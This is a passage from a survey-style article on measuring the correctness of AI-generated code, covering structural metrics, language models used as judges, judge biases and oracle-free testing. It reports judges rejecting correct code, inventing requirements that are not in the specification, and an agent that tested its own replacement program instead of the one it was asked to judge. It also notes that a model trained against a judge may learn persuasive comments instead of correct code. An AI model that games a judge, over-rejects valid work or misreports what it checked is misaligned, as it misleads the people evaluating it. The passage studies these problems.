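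They compared the cost of different systems at similar levels of schema validity, which can be measured without a reference. This avoids penalising unusual but correct queries, but it doesn't test whether the queries answer the questions.

*Sigma* (2025), a paper on more efficient language models, also scores the parts of KQL queries separately, but for tables and columns it measures only recall. A query can name extra columns without lowering those scores.

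### Ansible Aware for configuration code

Ansible is a tool that sets up computers from instructions in YAML, a text format made of keys and values. *Automated Code generation for Information Technology Tasks in YAML* (2023) introduced Ansible Aware, a structural score for this code, because running every generated task would mean installing software on many remote machines and checking the results.

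```yaml
- name: Ensure apache is at the latest version
  ansible.builtin.yum:
    name: httpd
    state: latest
```

The first line is a description and has no effect, so the scorer can ignore it. The second names a module, the part of Ansible that carries out the task, and the last two lines are its settings. The scorer compares each key and its value with the reference and averages the two results. A missing key scores 0. If a value contains further keys, the scorer compares those in the same way.

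Suppose a model writes `state: absent` instead of `state: latest`, which removes Apache instead of updating it. The key is right, so the line scores 0.5 if a wrong value scores 0. The other setting scores 1, so the two settings average 0.75. The module name is also right, so the whole task scores (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875.

Ansible Aware ignores keys that the generated code adds, on the grounds that a user can easily delete them, but the user has to notice them first. If a model adds `when: false` to an otherwise correct task, Ansible will always skip the task, yet the code still scores 1. The paper describes a plan to test a penalty for added keys.

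The same paper also introduced Schema Correct, which checks whether the code has a valid format. CodeGen-NL, a small model trained mostly on ordinary text, scored 71.26 out of 100 on this check but only 6.24 on Ansible Aware. Most of its output had a valid format but barely resembled the reference. The check can also be too strict. It rejects some older forms that Ansible still accepts, so even an exact copy of the reference can fail.

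*DocCGen* (2024) reused both scores but dropped exact match, since the order of keys in an Ansible module usually doesn't matter. It added a separate measure of whether the model had chosen the right module, so a wrong choice is visible even when the settings are correct.

### Equivalent code that looks different

A structural metric should give full marks to a correct query even if it differs from the reference, and low marks to a wrong query even if it resembles the reference. The table shows how exact set match and ETM would score both kinds of query, based on each method's published description.

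| Difference between the two queries | Equivalent? | Exact set match | ETM |
|---|---|---|---|
| `COUNT(*)` or `COUNT(id)`, where `id` is never empty | yes | reject | accept |
| A list after `IN`, or the same values joined by `OR` | yes | reject | accept |
| `salary > 50000` or `salary >= 50001`, for whole numbers | yes | reject | reject |
| `LIMIT 1` or `LIMIT 2` | no | accept | reject |
| Joining dogs to breeds by the breed's code or by its name | no | accept | reject |
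| A list of each employee's department, or the `UNION` of that list with itself | no | reject | accept |

ETM's mistake in the third row comes from a missing rule, which could be added. But no set of rules can cover every case, because a complete set could determine whether any two SQL queries are equivalent, which is impossible by Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

Adding rules can also create false accepts, as the last row shows. One of ETM's rules treats a query as equivalent to its `UNION` with itself, but `UNION` removes duplicates. On the original table of five employees, the query that lists departments returns five rows, while its `UNION` with itself returns two. Another rule always treats `LEFT JOIN` and `NOT IN` as interchangeable ways of finding unmatched rows, although they can return different results when a column contains empty (`NULL`) values. Models probably don't write such pairs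 often enough to affect the measured error rates much.

Scores with partial credit can rank a correct query below a wrong one. In the example about failed machines, a model could write `ago(60m)` instead of `ago(1h)`. The query would mean the same, but one of its four components would no longer match. Precision and recall would both be 0.75, so S would be 0.75 and Xcore would be 0.917, which is lower than the 0.952 for the wrong query with no time filter.

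This ranking depends on how the scorer counts components. If it counted every column, operator and value separately, the change to `60m` would lower the score less than the missing filter would, and the correct query would rank higher. The description of Xcore fits either method. A scorer could also convert all periods to seconds before comparing them, but it would need similar conversions for many other expressions.

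Ansible code has the same problem. On a machine that uses `yum`, the general `package` module can update Apache just as well as the `yum` module. Ansible Aware gives partial credit for closely related modules. If that credit is 0.5 for the module name, the correct task using `package` scores 0.75, less than the 0.875 for the task that removes Apache.

### Different code that looks almost the same

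NL2KQL's filter scores compare columns and values but not the operators between them. If a model writes `date < ago(1h)` instead of `date > ago(1h)`, the query returns records older than an hour instead of those from the past hour. It is still valid, reads the same table, and filters on the same column with the same value, so all five structural scores are perfect. The five scores also don't compare calculations directly, so a query that returns an average instead of a maximum can get perfect scores.

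Xcore includes operators, so it would detect the reversed comparison. But with one wrong component out of four, the reversed query would score 0.917, the same as the correct query with `ago(60m)`. A user who saw only the scores couldn't tell which query was correct.

ETM handles small differences better because it accepts a query only if the whole tree matches after rewriting. But a query with one wrong digit and a query about the wrong table both score 0, so the score can't show whether a model is getting closer to the right answer.

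A one-character error can make generated code overwrite the wrong variable. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes such an error in Ansible code meant to permanently set an environment variable, a named value that programs on a computer can read. The code searches a file for the line to replace. The correct search pattern includes `key=`, but some generated code searched only for `key`, so it also matched a variable called `keys` and could overwrite it. In a structural comparison, this error would appear as one slightly different value in an otherwise correct task. Running the task on a file that contains both variables would reveal the error, but running it on a file that contains only `key` would not.

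## Language models as judges of code

Structural scores reject correct code when its form falls outside their rules. A person who understood the code could often see that it was correct. A model judge is a language model used in place of that person. The evaluator gives the model a task and some code and asks whether the code is correct, usually without running it.

### From verdict to score

He et al. define a model judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the code and an optional reference. The type can be point-wise (judging one program on its own), pair-wise (choosing the better of two) or list-wise (ranking several). The judge must return a result, and may add an explanation and suggestions for improvement. For the salary query, the prompt might contain the question about engineers, the layout of the employee table, the generated query, and an instruction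 to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

Some evaluators also give the judge a reference query, tests or execution results. With a reference query, the judge only has to decide whether two queries do the same thing, rather than work out what the task requires, but it will reject correct code if the reference is wrong.

The simplest score is the share of programs that the judge calls correct. Suppose a share p of a system's programs really is correct, and the judge accepts wrong code at a rate a and rejects correct code at a rate r. The expected score is then

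$$m = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)\,a$$

With a = 0.10 and r = 0.20, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 52%. The lead of 20 points has shrunk to 14. In general, the judge multiplies every difference between systems by 1 − r − a, provided that it makes errors at the same rates on both. An evaluator who knows the two rates can recover the true share:

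$$p = \frac{m - a}{1 - r - a}$$

Measuring the rates requires code that is already known to be right or wrong, from test results or checked labels. (The designers of some judges, such as FLEX, aimed for agreement with human experts instead.)

### Two designs for comparing queries

LLM-SQL-Solver, which Alrashed and colleagues used for comparison in their work on AI operators, includes two ways of prompting a model to compare SQL queries.

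In the first, "Miniature and Mull", the model invents a small database and works out what each query would return. It then changes the database and tries again. For the salary example, it might start with Ada and Ben, two engineers who earn more than $50,000, so both queries return both names. If it lowers Ben's salary to $47,000, only the query without the salary filter still returns Ben, so the queries aren't equivalent.

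The model does all of this without the solver and real database engine that SpotIt relies on, so it can overlook the change that would reveal a difference or get a result wrong. An evaluator could check any difference the model reports by running both queries on the invented database, but there is no comparable check when the model reports no difference.

In the second design, "Explain and Compare", the model explains both queries before comparing them. The explanations might be "names of engineers who earn more than $50,000" and "names of engineers", which makes it obvious that the second query lacks the salary condition. Explaining the queries is less likely to help when the explanations leave out the detail that matters, such as whether a query removes duplicates.

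According to Zeng and colleagues, LLM-SQL-Solver found GPT-4 promising but still unreliable on complex queries. They built their own judge for Dataverse, Microsoft's platform for business data. The judge first standardises the formatting and accepts pairs of queries whose text or components match. GPT-4 then judges each remaining pair three times, and if the verdicts differ, the system can run GPT-4 five times and take the majority.

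Zeng and colleagues labelled 77 pairs of queries by hand, 56 of them equivalent. The text comparison alone recognised 31 of the 56 and accepted no inequivalent pairs, so it could avoid many calls to the model. In the first test of GPT-4, it correctly classified 89% of the equivalent pairs and 82% of the inequivalent ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 11 inequivalent pairs, two of which GPT-4 wrongly accepted, so the 82% is very uncertain. Later versions classified every pair in the original data correctly, but the researchers had been using that data to improve the system.

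A second test used 160 synthetic pairs of queries that matched or differed in common ways. GPT-4o had particular trouble recognising that a query with a subquery could be equivalent to one with a join. Zeng and colleagues therefore added a step that rewrites subqueries as joins, along with the Miniature and Mull prompt.

| Pairs | First version correct | Revised version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 equivalent | 61.25% | 95% |
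| 80 inequivalent | 90% | 83.75% |

False rejects fell from 31 to 4, but false accepts rose from 8 to 13. Zeng and colleagues attribute the increase to the rewriting, although the imagined databases were part of the same change and could also have contributed if they lacked rows on which the queries return different results.

For business use, Zeng and colleagues also consider "weak equivalence", under which queries count as equivalent if they would most likely return the same results on the data used in practice. This avoids rejecting useful queries over trivial differences, but a judge that applies it no longer estimates strict functional correctness.

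### GPT-4-turbo against unit tests

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compares the verdicts of eight language models with the results of unit tests. Each model saw a description, the first line of a function and a candidate implementation, but no reference solution or tests. The candidates were 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions written by the same eight models and by human programmers.

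Crupi and colleagues first removed problems whose tests were clearly unreliable. They removed 59 because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests, and 27 others because a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as zero, passed them.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. For Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, not far above chance. At these error rates, a 10-point difference between two systems would shrink to about 2 points in the judge's scores for Java and 1 point for Python.

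Four authors examined a sample of the eight judges' mistakes, and two more resolved disagreements. Among the false accepts, 37% occurred because the judge missed a bug, 32% involved code elsewhere in the project that the judge wasn't given, and 27% came from ambiguous descriptions. A third of the false rejects were based on made-up details, such as a flaw in a statement that wasn't in the function.

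GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which pass their tests, compared with 28% of all passing Java functions. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code is less natural to a language model. Another possible reason is that the models' passing functions come from easier problems. Crupi and colleagues also found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own code more than other models' code, but the effect size was negligible.

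A further experiment used 332 functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had both correctly accepted. Each function was altered in two ways, once with a small automatically inserted bug and once with a harmless change, such as a new variable name or a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo rejected at least 88% of the functions with bugs, but it also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions with harmless changes. It caught inserted bugs far more often than it caught the models' own mistakes, so a test with only inserted bugs would have made it look much more reliable.

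### Choosing between two programs

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind Xcore) tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair. Its 5,352 pairs are based on programming competition problems and cover writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests. In the first two tasks, one program passes all the tests and the other fails at least one. In the third, the judge has to pick the unit test with the right expected output. The judge gets every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

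The average accuracy of 26 judges over the three tasks ranged from 53% to 82%. Models that reason at length before answering did best, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason this way, scored 59%. Models trained specifically as judges were not always more accurate. One with 70 billion parameters scored 56%, while Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model with 8 billion, scored 66%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

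Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues also asked ten judges to score each program separately from 1 to 5. Between 37% and 60% of the pairs tied, so this method often couldn't identify the better program.

A pair-wise judge can choose the better of two programs, but it can't mark both as wrong. Evaluators can therefore use it to rank systems or pick one of several attempts, but not to estimate what share of a system's programs is correct.

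### A judge that must write out its evidence

The judges so far saw a small amount of code and could reach a verdict without showing how. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, gave a judge access to a whole software project and required evidence for each step. The judge, an agent, can search and read the files but can't run the project's code or tests. It has to decide whether two patches would give the same test results, using a template with four parts:

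1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. For each test, trace the code and predict whether it will pass with each patch.
3. If the predictions differ, name the test and the code responsible.
4. Conclude whether the patches are equivalent.

In one example, two patches to Django were meant to print a year as two digits. The first contains `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`. For the year 476, Python's built-in `format` would return "76", the same as the second patch, and a judge without the template called the patches equivalent. With the template, the judge looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the first patch would crash.

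On 170 deliberately difficult pairs, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 89%, but the judge took almost three times as many steps. Ugare and Chandra then sampled 200 patches written by an agent, half of them correct, and asked the judge to compare each one with the developers' fix. They checked the verdicts against real test runs.

| Method | Agreement with test runs |
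|---|---|
| Text similarity, with the best cutoff for this sample | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one call | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exploring the project | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exploring with the template | 93% |

Access to the project made little difference until the judge also had to use the template. With 14 errors in 200 patches, a 95% confidence interval for the last result is about 89% to 96%. Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of error:

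- The judge assumed what a function did without tracing it fully, despite the instructions.
- It guessed the behaviour of an outside library from function names because the source code wasn't available.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the tests wouldn't reveal it.

The template makes the first error easier for a person to find, because a missing step is visible in the written trace, but it can't supply the source code of a missing library.

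The 93% figure measures agreement with SWE-bench's tests, which accept some wrong patches. Even a judge that correctly predicted every test result would accept those patches.

### Judges from the second half of 2026

In newer studies, models reject correct code much more often than they accept buggy code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones. Rejection rates for correct programs ranged from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna.

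Also asking the judges for an explanation and a fix raised false rejects to 16.0% but hardly changed false accepts. With this longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 3.8% of correct programs, while the smaller Haiku model rejected 18.6%. Showing the six judges what each program returned for the examples in its task description reduced false rejects by only 1.5 points.

Many of the rejections were justified. Farrag had already checked the labels with the strongest public tests, but further checks exposed defects in 79 programs labelled correct. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5, even though 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Farrag found 39 of the defective programs by investigating rejections, and a judge had already identified the defect in 29 of them. With corrected labels, false rejects fell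 to 3.7% for verdicts alone and 5.9% with explanations and fixes. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked mainly at rejected programs and could have missed defects in accepted ones.

Farrag also gave 300 Python programs to an agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra that could run code. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. A successful run showed that the replacement worked, but gave no evidence that the original was wrong.

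*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It used 114 pairs of designs, each with one correct and one buggy design for the same specification. Simulation confirmed the labels, and the judge saw one design at a time. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Judges misapplied Verilog's rules or invented requirements about timing or coding style that weren't in the specification.

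The last column of this table applies the formula for differences between systems to the measured error rates.

| Judge | Code | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | What remains of a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Java | 50% | 28% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4-turbo (Crupi and colleagues) | Python | 35% | 54% | 1.1 points |
| Six models together (Farrag, original labels) | Python and Java | 1.0% | 10.6% | 8.8 points |
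| GPT-4.1 (Mahmud) | Verilog | 1.8% | 58.8% | 3.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Mahmud) | Verilog | 3.5% | 1.8% | 9.5 points |

The best recent judges are useful, but the table doesn't measure how much judges have improved since GPT-4-turbo, because the three studies used different code. Crupi and colleagues used functions from real projects, which may be harder to judge than short exercises.

Weaker judges made mistakes partly because they gave the verdict before the reason, as Mahmud's standard prompt asked. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then a reason that supported the opposite one. Asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic and give its reason first raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking it to trace the logic but still give the verdict first didn't help. Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help either. Voting can correct random mistakes but not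 ones that a model makes every time, and all five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs.

### Order, tone and other biases

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the pairs from CodeJudgeBench to measure how irrelevant information affects a judge. They left both programs unchanged and added a short note to the prompt. For example, one note described the first response as confident and the second as hesitant, and another called the first a refined revision of the second. They tested each note with the correct program first and, for two of the three judges, also with it second.

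The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, on code generation. The averages weight the two positions equally.

| Description of the first response | Accuracy, correct program first | Accuracy, correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Confident in tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| A refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
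| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first program about 92% of the time, whether or not that program was correct. Its average accuracy across the two orders barely changed, because it did better when the correct program came first and worse when it came second. Evaluators often swap the order and average the results to deal with position bias, but the average alone would have hidden this effect almost completely. They also need to report how often the judge changes its choice when the order is swapped.

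This judge scored close to chance even without a note, which probably made it easy to influence. Qwen3-4B, which averaged about 71%, was less affected. The note about a refined revision raised its accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when the correct program came first, and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when it came second. But Qwen3-4B answered in the required format for only about 44% of inputs, so its scores may not represent the full benchmark.

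The third judge was a GPT model whose version Zhao and colleagues don't specify. They tested it only with the correct response first, so a higher score with a note could mean a stronger preference for the first response. Drops in its score are easier to interpret. When choosing the correct unit test, it scored 77.5% without a note. Its score fell to 62.5% when the prompt attributed the first, correct response to the well-known model AlphaCode2 and the second to an anonymous system, and to 61.0% with a note that the first response contained rich formatting and trivia.

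An evaluator can leave out names and descriptions like these, but generated code can contain similar claims in its comments. Jiang and colleagues found that removing the comments lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%, presumably because some comments help explain the code. If developers train a model to get high scores from a judge, it may learn to write persuasive comments instead of correct programs.

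### The circularity objection

All the error rates in these studies come from code that someone could test. But evaluators most need a model judge for code that nobody can run, such as a query on logs that have expired. When they use the judge on such code, its mistakes go unnoticed because there are no execution results to check its verdicts against.

Code that is easy to run tends to be short, self-contained and written in a common language, while a query from a Microsoft incident ticket is in KQL and may depend on private tables that the judge has never seen. The judge may also have less information than Ugare and Chandra's, which could read the tests and the developers' fix. Neither exists for a new problem.

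Error rates also depend on the kind of bug. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one, the 12 judges missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments and the artificial one in 9 of 504. The same judge can also have very different error rates in two studies. When giving only a verdict, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of Mahmud's correct Verilog designs and 10.8% of Farrag's programs labelled correct, though some of Farrag's labels were wrong.

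Such differences make it unreliable to correct a judge's score with error rates measured on another task. Suppose a judge accepts 72% of all the programs a system writes, including 1% of the incorrect ones. If it rejects 10.6% of correct programs, the system's corrected accuracy is 80%. If it rejects only 3.7%, the corrected accuracy is 75%. Without the rejection rate for the new task, the evaluator can't tell which estimate is right.

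Code often can't be run for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is to read. A KQL query, for example, is no harder to understand after its logs expire. An evaluator could therefore measure a judge's accuracy on similar queries while their logs still exist, without showing it the results. Farrag also found that judges identified real defects the tests had missed, which counts against the idea that judges can only imitate tests. If a judge names a specific input and the wrong output the code would produce, a person can check that claim even without a working environment.

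This reply is convincing for expired logs if the test queries resemble the ones the judge will later face. It is weaker when the missing data would also have helped the judge. For example, without access to a confidential table, both a person and the judge may be unaware that its status column contains "FAILED" instead of "failed".

A direct test for incident queries would start by saving the logs for a random sample of new tickets. The judge would evaluate the generated queries with only the information it normally has, and the evaluator would then run them on the saved logs. To support the reply, the judge's false accept and false reject rates would have to be close to those measured earlier on other services, and remain stable for new kinds of incident and for queries written by newer models. None of the judge studies described here included such a test.

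## Judging code when no correct answer is known

Some code can't be run for scoring, such as a query on expired logs, but even code that runs may have no known correct result. Suppose a manager asks a company's database assistant which customers placed orders in 2024. The assistant writes a query, runs it on the live database and returns a list of names. No reference query exists because the manager has only just thought of the question, and the manager doesn't know the answer either.

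Software testers call this the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, including those that people write "to determine the answer in the first place", in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes an ideal oracle as sound, meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete, meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour. Without a reference answer, evaluators usually have to settle for a partial oracle that catches some errors.

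### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check a sine program using the rule sin(π − x) = sin(x). If the program returns clearly different values for 1.3 and π − 1.3, it has a bug. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives this rule as an example of a metamorphic relation, a known relationship between the outputs for different inputs. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove that a program is correct, since one that always returns 0 also satisfies it.

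Relations for searches and database queries often concern what one result must contain. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example that a search for all universities in Asia should include every result of a search for all universities in Taiwan. Similarly, narrowing a date range can't increase a count of events. If f counts the events in a period, then

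$$A \subseteq B \implies f(A) \le f(B)$$

Suppose a model writes a function that counts machine failures between two times. The logs contain 1,000 failures, including 40 from the past day, 5 of which happened in the past hour. The tester doesn't know these numbers but can run the function for both periods and compare the results.

| Generated function | Past hour | Past day | Relation holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
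| Correct | 5 | 40 | yes |
| Reverses the comparison with the start time | 995 | 960 | no |
| Ignores the period | 1,000 | 1,000 | yes |

The relation exposes the reversed comparison, an error that all five of NL2KQL's structural scores would miss. It doesn't expose the function that ignores the period. A stricter relation does, by requiring the failures in the past hour and in the 23 hours before it to add up to the day's total. The function returns 1,000 for all three periods, so the two parts add up to 2,000 instead of 1,000.

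A relation that holds for one question can be wrong for another. For example, narrowing the date range can raise an average, a sum that includes refunds, or the number of customers who placed no orders. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), the main weakness of metamorphic testing is that the relations may be invalid, because people guess, mine or crowdsource them. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a manual check of 937 violations on language tasks found that a large share were false alarms.

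### Changing the question instead of the code

A generated SQL query often has no settings to vary, so Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) vary the question in *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting*. In one example, the question is about customers who ordered in 2024. A model writes the filter `order_date = '2024'`, but the column contains full dates such as 2024-05-03. The query returns nothing and gives no error message, so a manager may conclude that nobody ordered.

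Their tool, MRSQLGen, checks a query in four steps.

1. Rewrite the question in several ways, each with an expected relation between the new result and the original one. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the relations as equivalence, subset and superset.
2. Ask the model to write a query for each new question.
3. Run all the queries on the same database.
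4. Flag the original query if most of the expected relations fail.

For example, a new question could ask about only the first half of 2024, and its answer should be a subset of the full year's customers. If the model writes `BETWEEN '2024-01-01' AND '2024-06-30'`, the query returns Alice, Bob and Charlie. The full-year query returned an empty list, which can't contain these three, so at least one of the two queries is wrong.

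The failed relation doesn't reveal which query is wrong, which is why MRSQLGen takes a vote. If r is the original result, $r_i$ is the result for the i-th of n rewritten questions, and $R_i$ is the expected relation between them, it flags the original query when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\neg R_i(r, r_i)\right] > \rho n$$

where ρ is 0.5 for a simple majority. The vote prevents a single bad rewrite from causing a false alarm. But if the model makes the same formatting mistake in every query, all the results are empty and every relation holds.

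With CodeLlama, an older open model, MRSQLGen detected wrong queries with an F1 score of 0.805 on Spider and 0.944 on BIRD. A model judge scored about 0.25 on each. These scores are hard to interpret without CodeLlama's error rate, because a detector can get a high F1 score by flagging every query when most are wrong. If a model gets 80% of questions wrong, for example, flagging every query gives an F1 score of 0.89. Lin and colleagues also used execution accuracy to decide which queries were wrong, so their labels are affected by its false accepts and by the errors in BIRD's references.

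Yang and colleagues check the choice of tables and columns separately. Their method, SQLHD, first asks the model to list the tables and columns a question needs. Replacing a phrase in the question with a synonym should not change the list, so any change counts as an error. The second stage tests the SQL with nine further relations, some of which change a comparison range or ask for the opposite extreme. F1 scores ranged from 69% to 83%.

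### Agreement among generated programs

An evaluator can also run different programs on the same input and compare their outputs. Barr and colleagues trace this idea to the pseudo-oracle, a second version of a program written independently by another team. Some fault-tolerant systems run several versions and take a vote on each output. A language model can write 100 versions for much less than it costs to pay several teams.

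Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used agreement to choose one program from many. (This is a different team from the one that created HumanEval.) Their method has a model write both the programs and the tests, then groups together programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group's score is

$$\text{score} = \text{number of programs in the group} \times \text{number of tests they pass}$$

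For the task "return the square of a number", a model might write two programs that square the number and one that cubes it. It might also write five tests, which expect 0 for 0, 1 for 1, 9 for 3, 8 for 2 and 27 for 3. The last two tests are wrong. The squaring programs pass three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. The cubing program passes four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the squaring programs, even though the cubing program passes more tests.

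With 100 programs per problem, this method raised the pass@1 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the competition-level problems in APPS, pass@1 rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%, because few of the programs were correct.

### A minimum error rate from disagreement

CodeT picks a program without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, show that disagreement gives a lower limit on the error rate. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, X a random input and f* the correct function. Their measure, incoherence, is the probability I that the two programs give different outputs. The error E is the probability that one program gives a wrong output:

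$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big)$$

If two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The probability of a difference therefore can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong. Both of these equal E, so

$$I \le 2E, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad E \ge \frac{I}{2}$$

Suppose seven of ten programs return 9 for some input and three return 11. Two programs drawn at random, with repeats allowed, disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the error for this input is at least half that, or 21%. The actual error is 30% if 9 is correct, 70% if 11 is correct, and 100% if both are wrong, so the disagreement rate gives a lower bound on the error but no upper bound.

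The formula also assumes that each input has only one correct output. When a task involves ties, random choices or an ambiguous question, correct programs can produce different outputs, and it would then indicate an error where there is none.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. For each task, they generated ten programs and 1,000 inputs. They used the reference solutions only to measure errors. A model's programs disagreed with one another on 69% of the MBPP tasks where they made errors, and on 66% of such tasks in HumanEval. Ranking the models by the share of tasks without disagreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share without errors (Spearman correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

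Using more programs per task detects more of the tasks with errors, but the cost rises quickly. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40% of the tasks with errors for $1.76, ten detected 72% for $8.81, and fifty detected 81% for $43.95.

*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) uses disagreement to decide when to withhold an answer. This brought false accepts close to zero, but such a system may also withhold correct answers.

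### When the programs share a mistake

If all the programs make the same mistake, they never disagree. I is then 0 even if E is 1, so the guaranteed lower bound on the error is zero.

CodeT has the same weakness because it assumes that wrong programs rarely behave alike. One HumanEval problem is to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. Some generated programs added up the whole list instead. For [2, 1, 4], the first and last values sum to 6, so the correct result is [4, 2, 1]. The whole list sums to 7, so the wrong programs return [1, 2, 4]. Four wrong programs agreed on 138 tests, for a score of 552, while three correct ones agreed on 158, for a score of 474. CodeT therefore chose a wrong program. With one of the Codex models, it failed to rank a correct program first on 53 of the 164 problems, even though one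 was available.

Shared mistakes seem to matter more for some stronger models. The table shows results on MBPP from Valentin and colleagues.

| Model | Average error | Average disagreement | Tasks with errors detected | Average error when all programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 29.8% | 94.3% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 11.2% | 72.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.2% | 5.8% | 48.2% | 21.4% |
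| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.9% | 4.5% | 40.2% | 21.5% |

For the small Llama model, agreement is a fairly good sign of correctness, since the error rate falls from 40.2% to 15.4% when all its programs agree. For Claude 4 Opus, it falls only from 27.2% to 21.4%. On HumanEval, Opus had an average error of 6.3%, but its programs disagreed on just 0.7% of inputs, so the minimum error that this disagreement guaranteed was about 0.3%.

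Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these shared mistakes may come from ambiguous descriptions or wrong references. Either way, agreement between programs from one model is weak evidence that they match the reference.

More varied programs could expose more mistakes. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, though a higher temperature may also cause extra mistakes that are easy to detect. Lin and colleagues found that asking a small Mistral model ten rewritten versions of a question activated 67% of its neurons, compared with 26% when they repeated the same question ten times. This suggests that rewriting makes the model work through the problem in more varied ways, but it doesn't show that the model's mistakes become independent.

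### Comparing a query with its question

Agreement and metamorphic tests require running code, usually several times. STEF, the method in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, needs only the user's question, the assistant's more detailed version of it, the generated SQL, and optional rules for the application. It is meant for monitoring live systems that have no reference queries.

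1. A language model extracts the requested outputs, calculations, filters and groupings from the question.
2. It extracts the same features from the SQL.
3. STEF compares the two and classifies how well the filters match.
4. The model gives an overall verdict and states its confidence, from 0 to 1.

| Filters in the SQL | Points | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the question requires | 5 | Correct | 5 |
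| All, plus others | 4 | Likely correct | 3 |
| Only some | 3 | Potentially incorrect | 2 |
| None | 0 | Incorrect | 0 |

With F for the filter points and V for the verdict points, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{F + V + L}{10} \times 100 \times \Gamma$$

L is 1 if the application's rules allow every extra filter, such as one that excludes deleted records, and 0 otherwise. Γ is 1.0 if the model's confidence is at least 0.85, 0.8 if it is at least 0.65, and 0.5 below that.

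The query for engineers who earn more than $50,000 leaves out the salary filter. STEF should detect this and give 3 points for the filters. With a confident verdict of "incorrect", the query scores 30.

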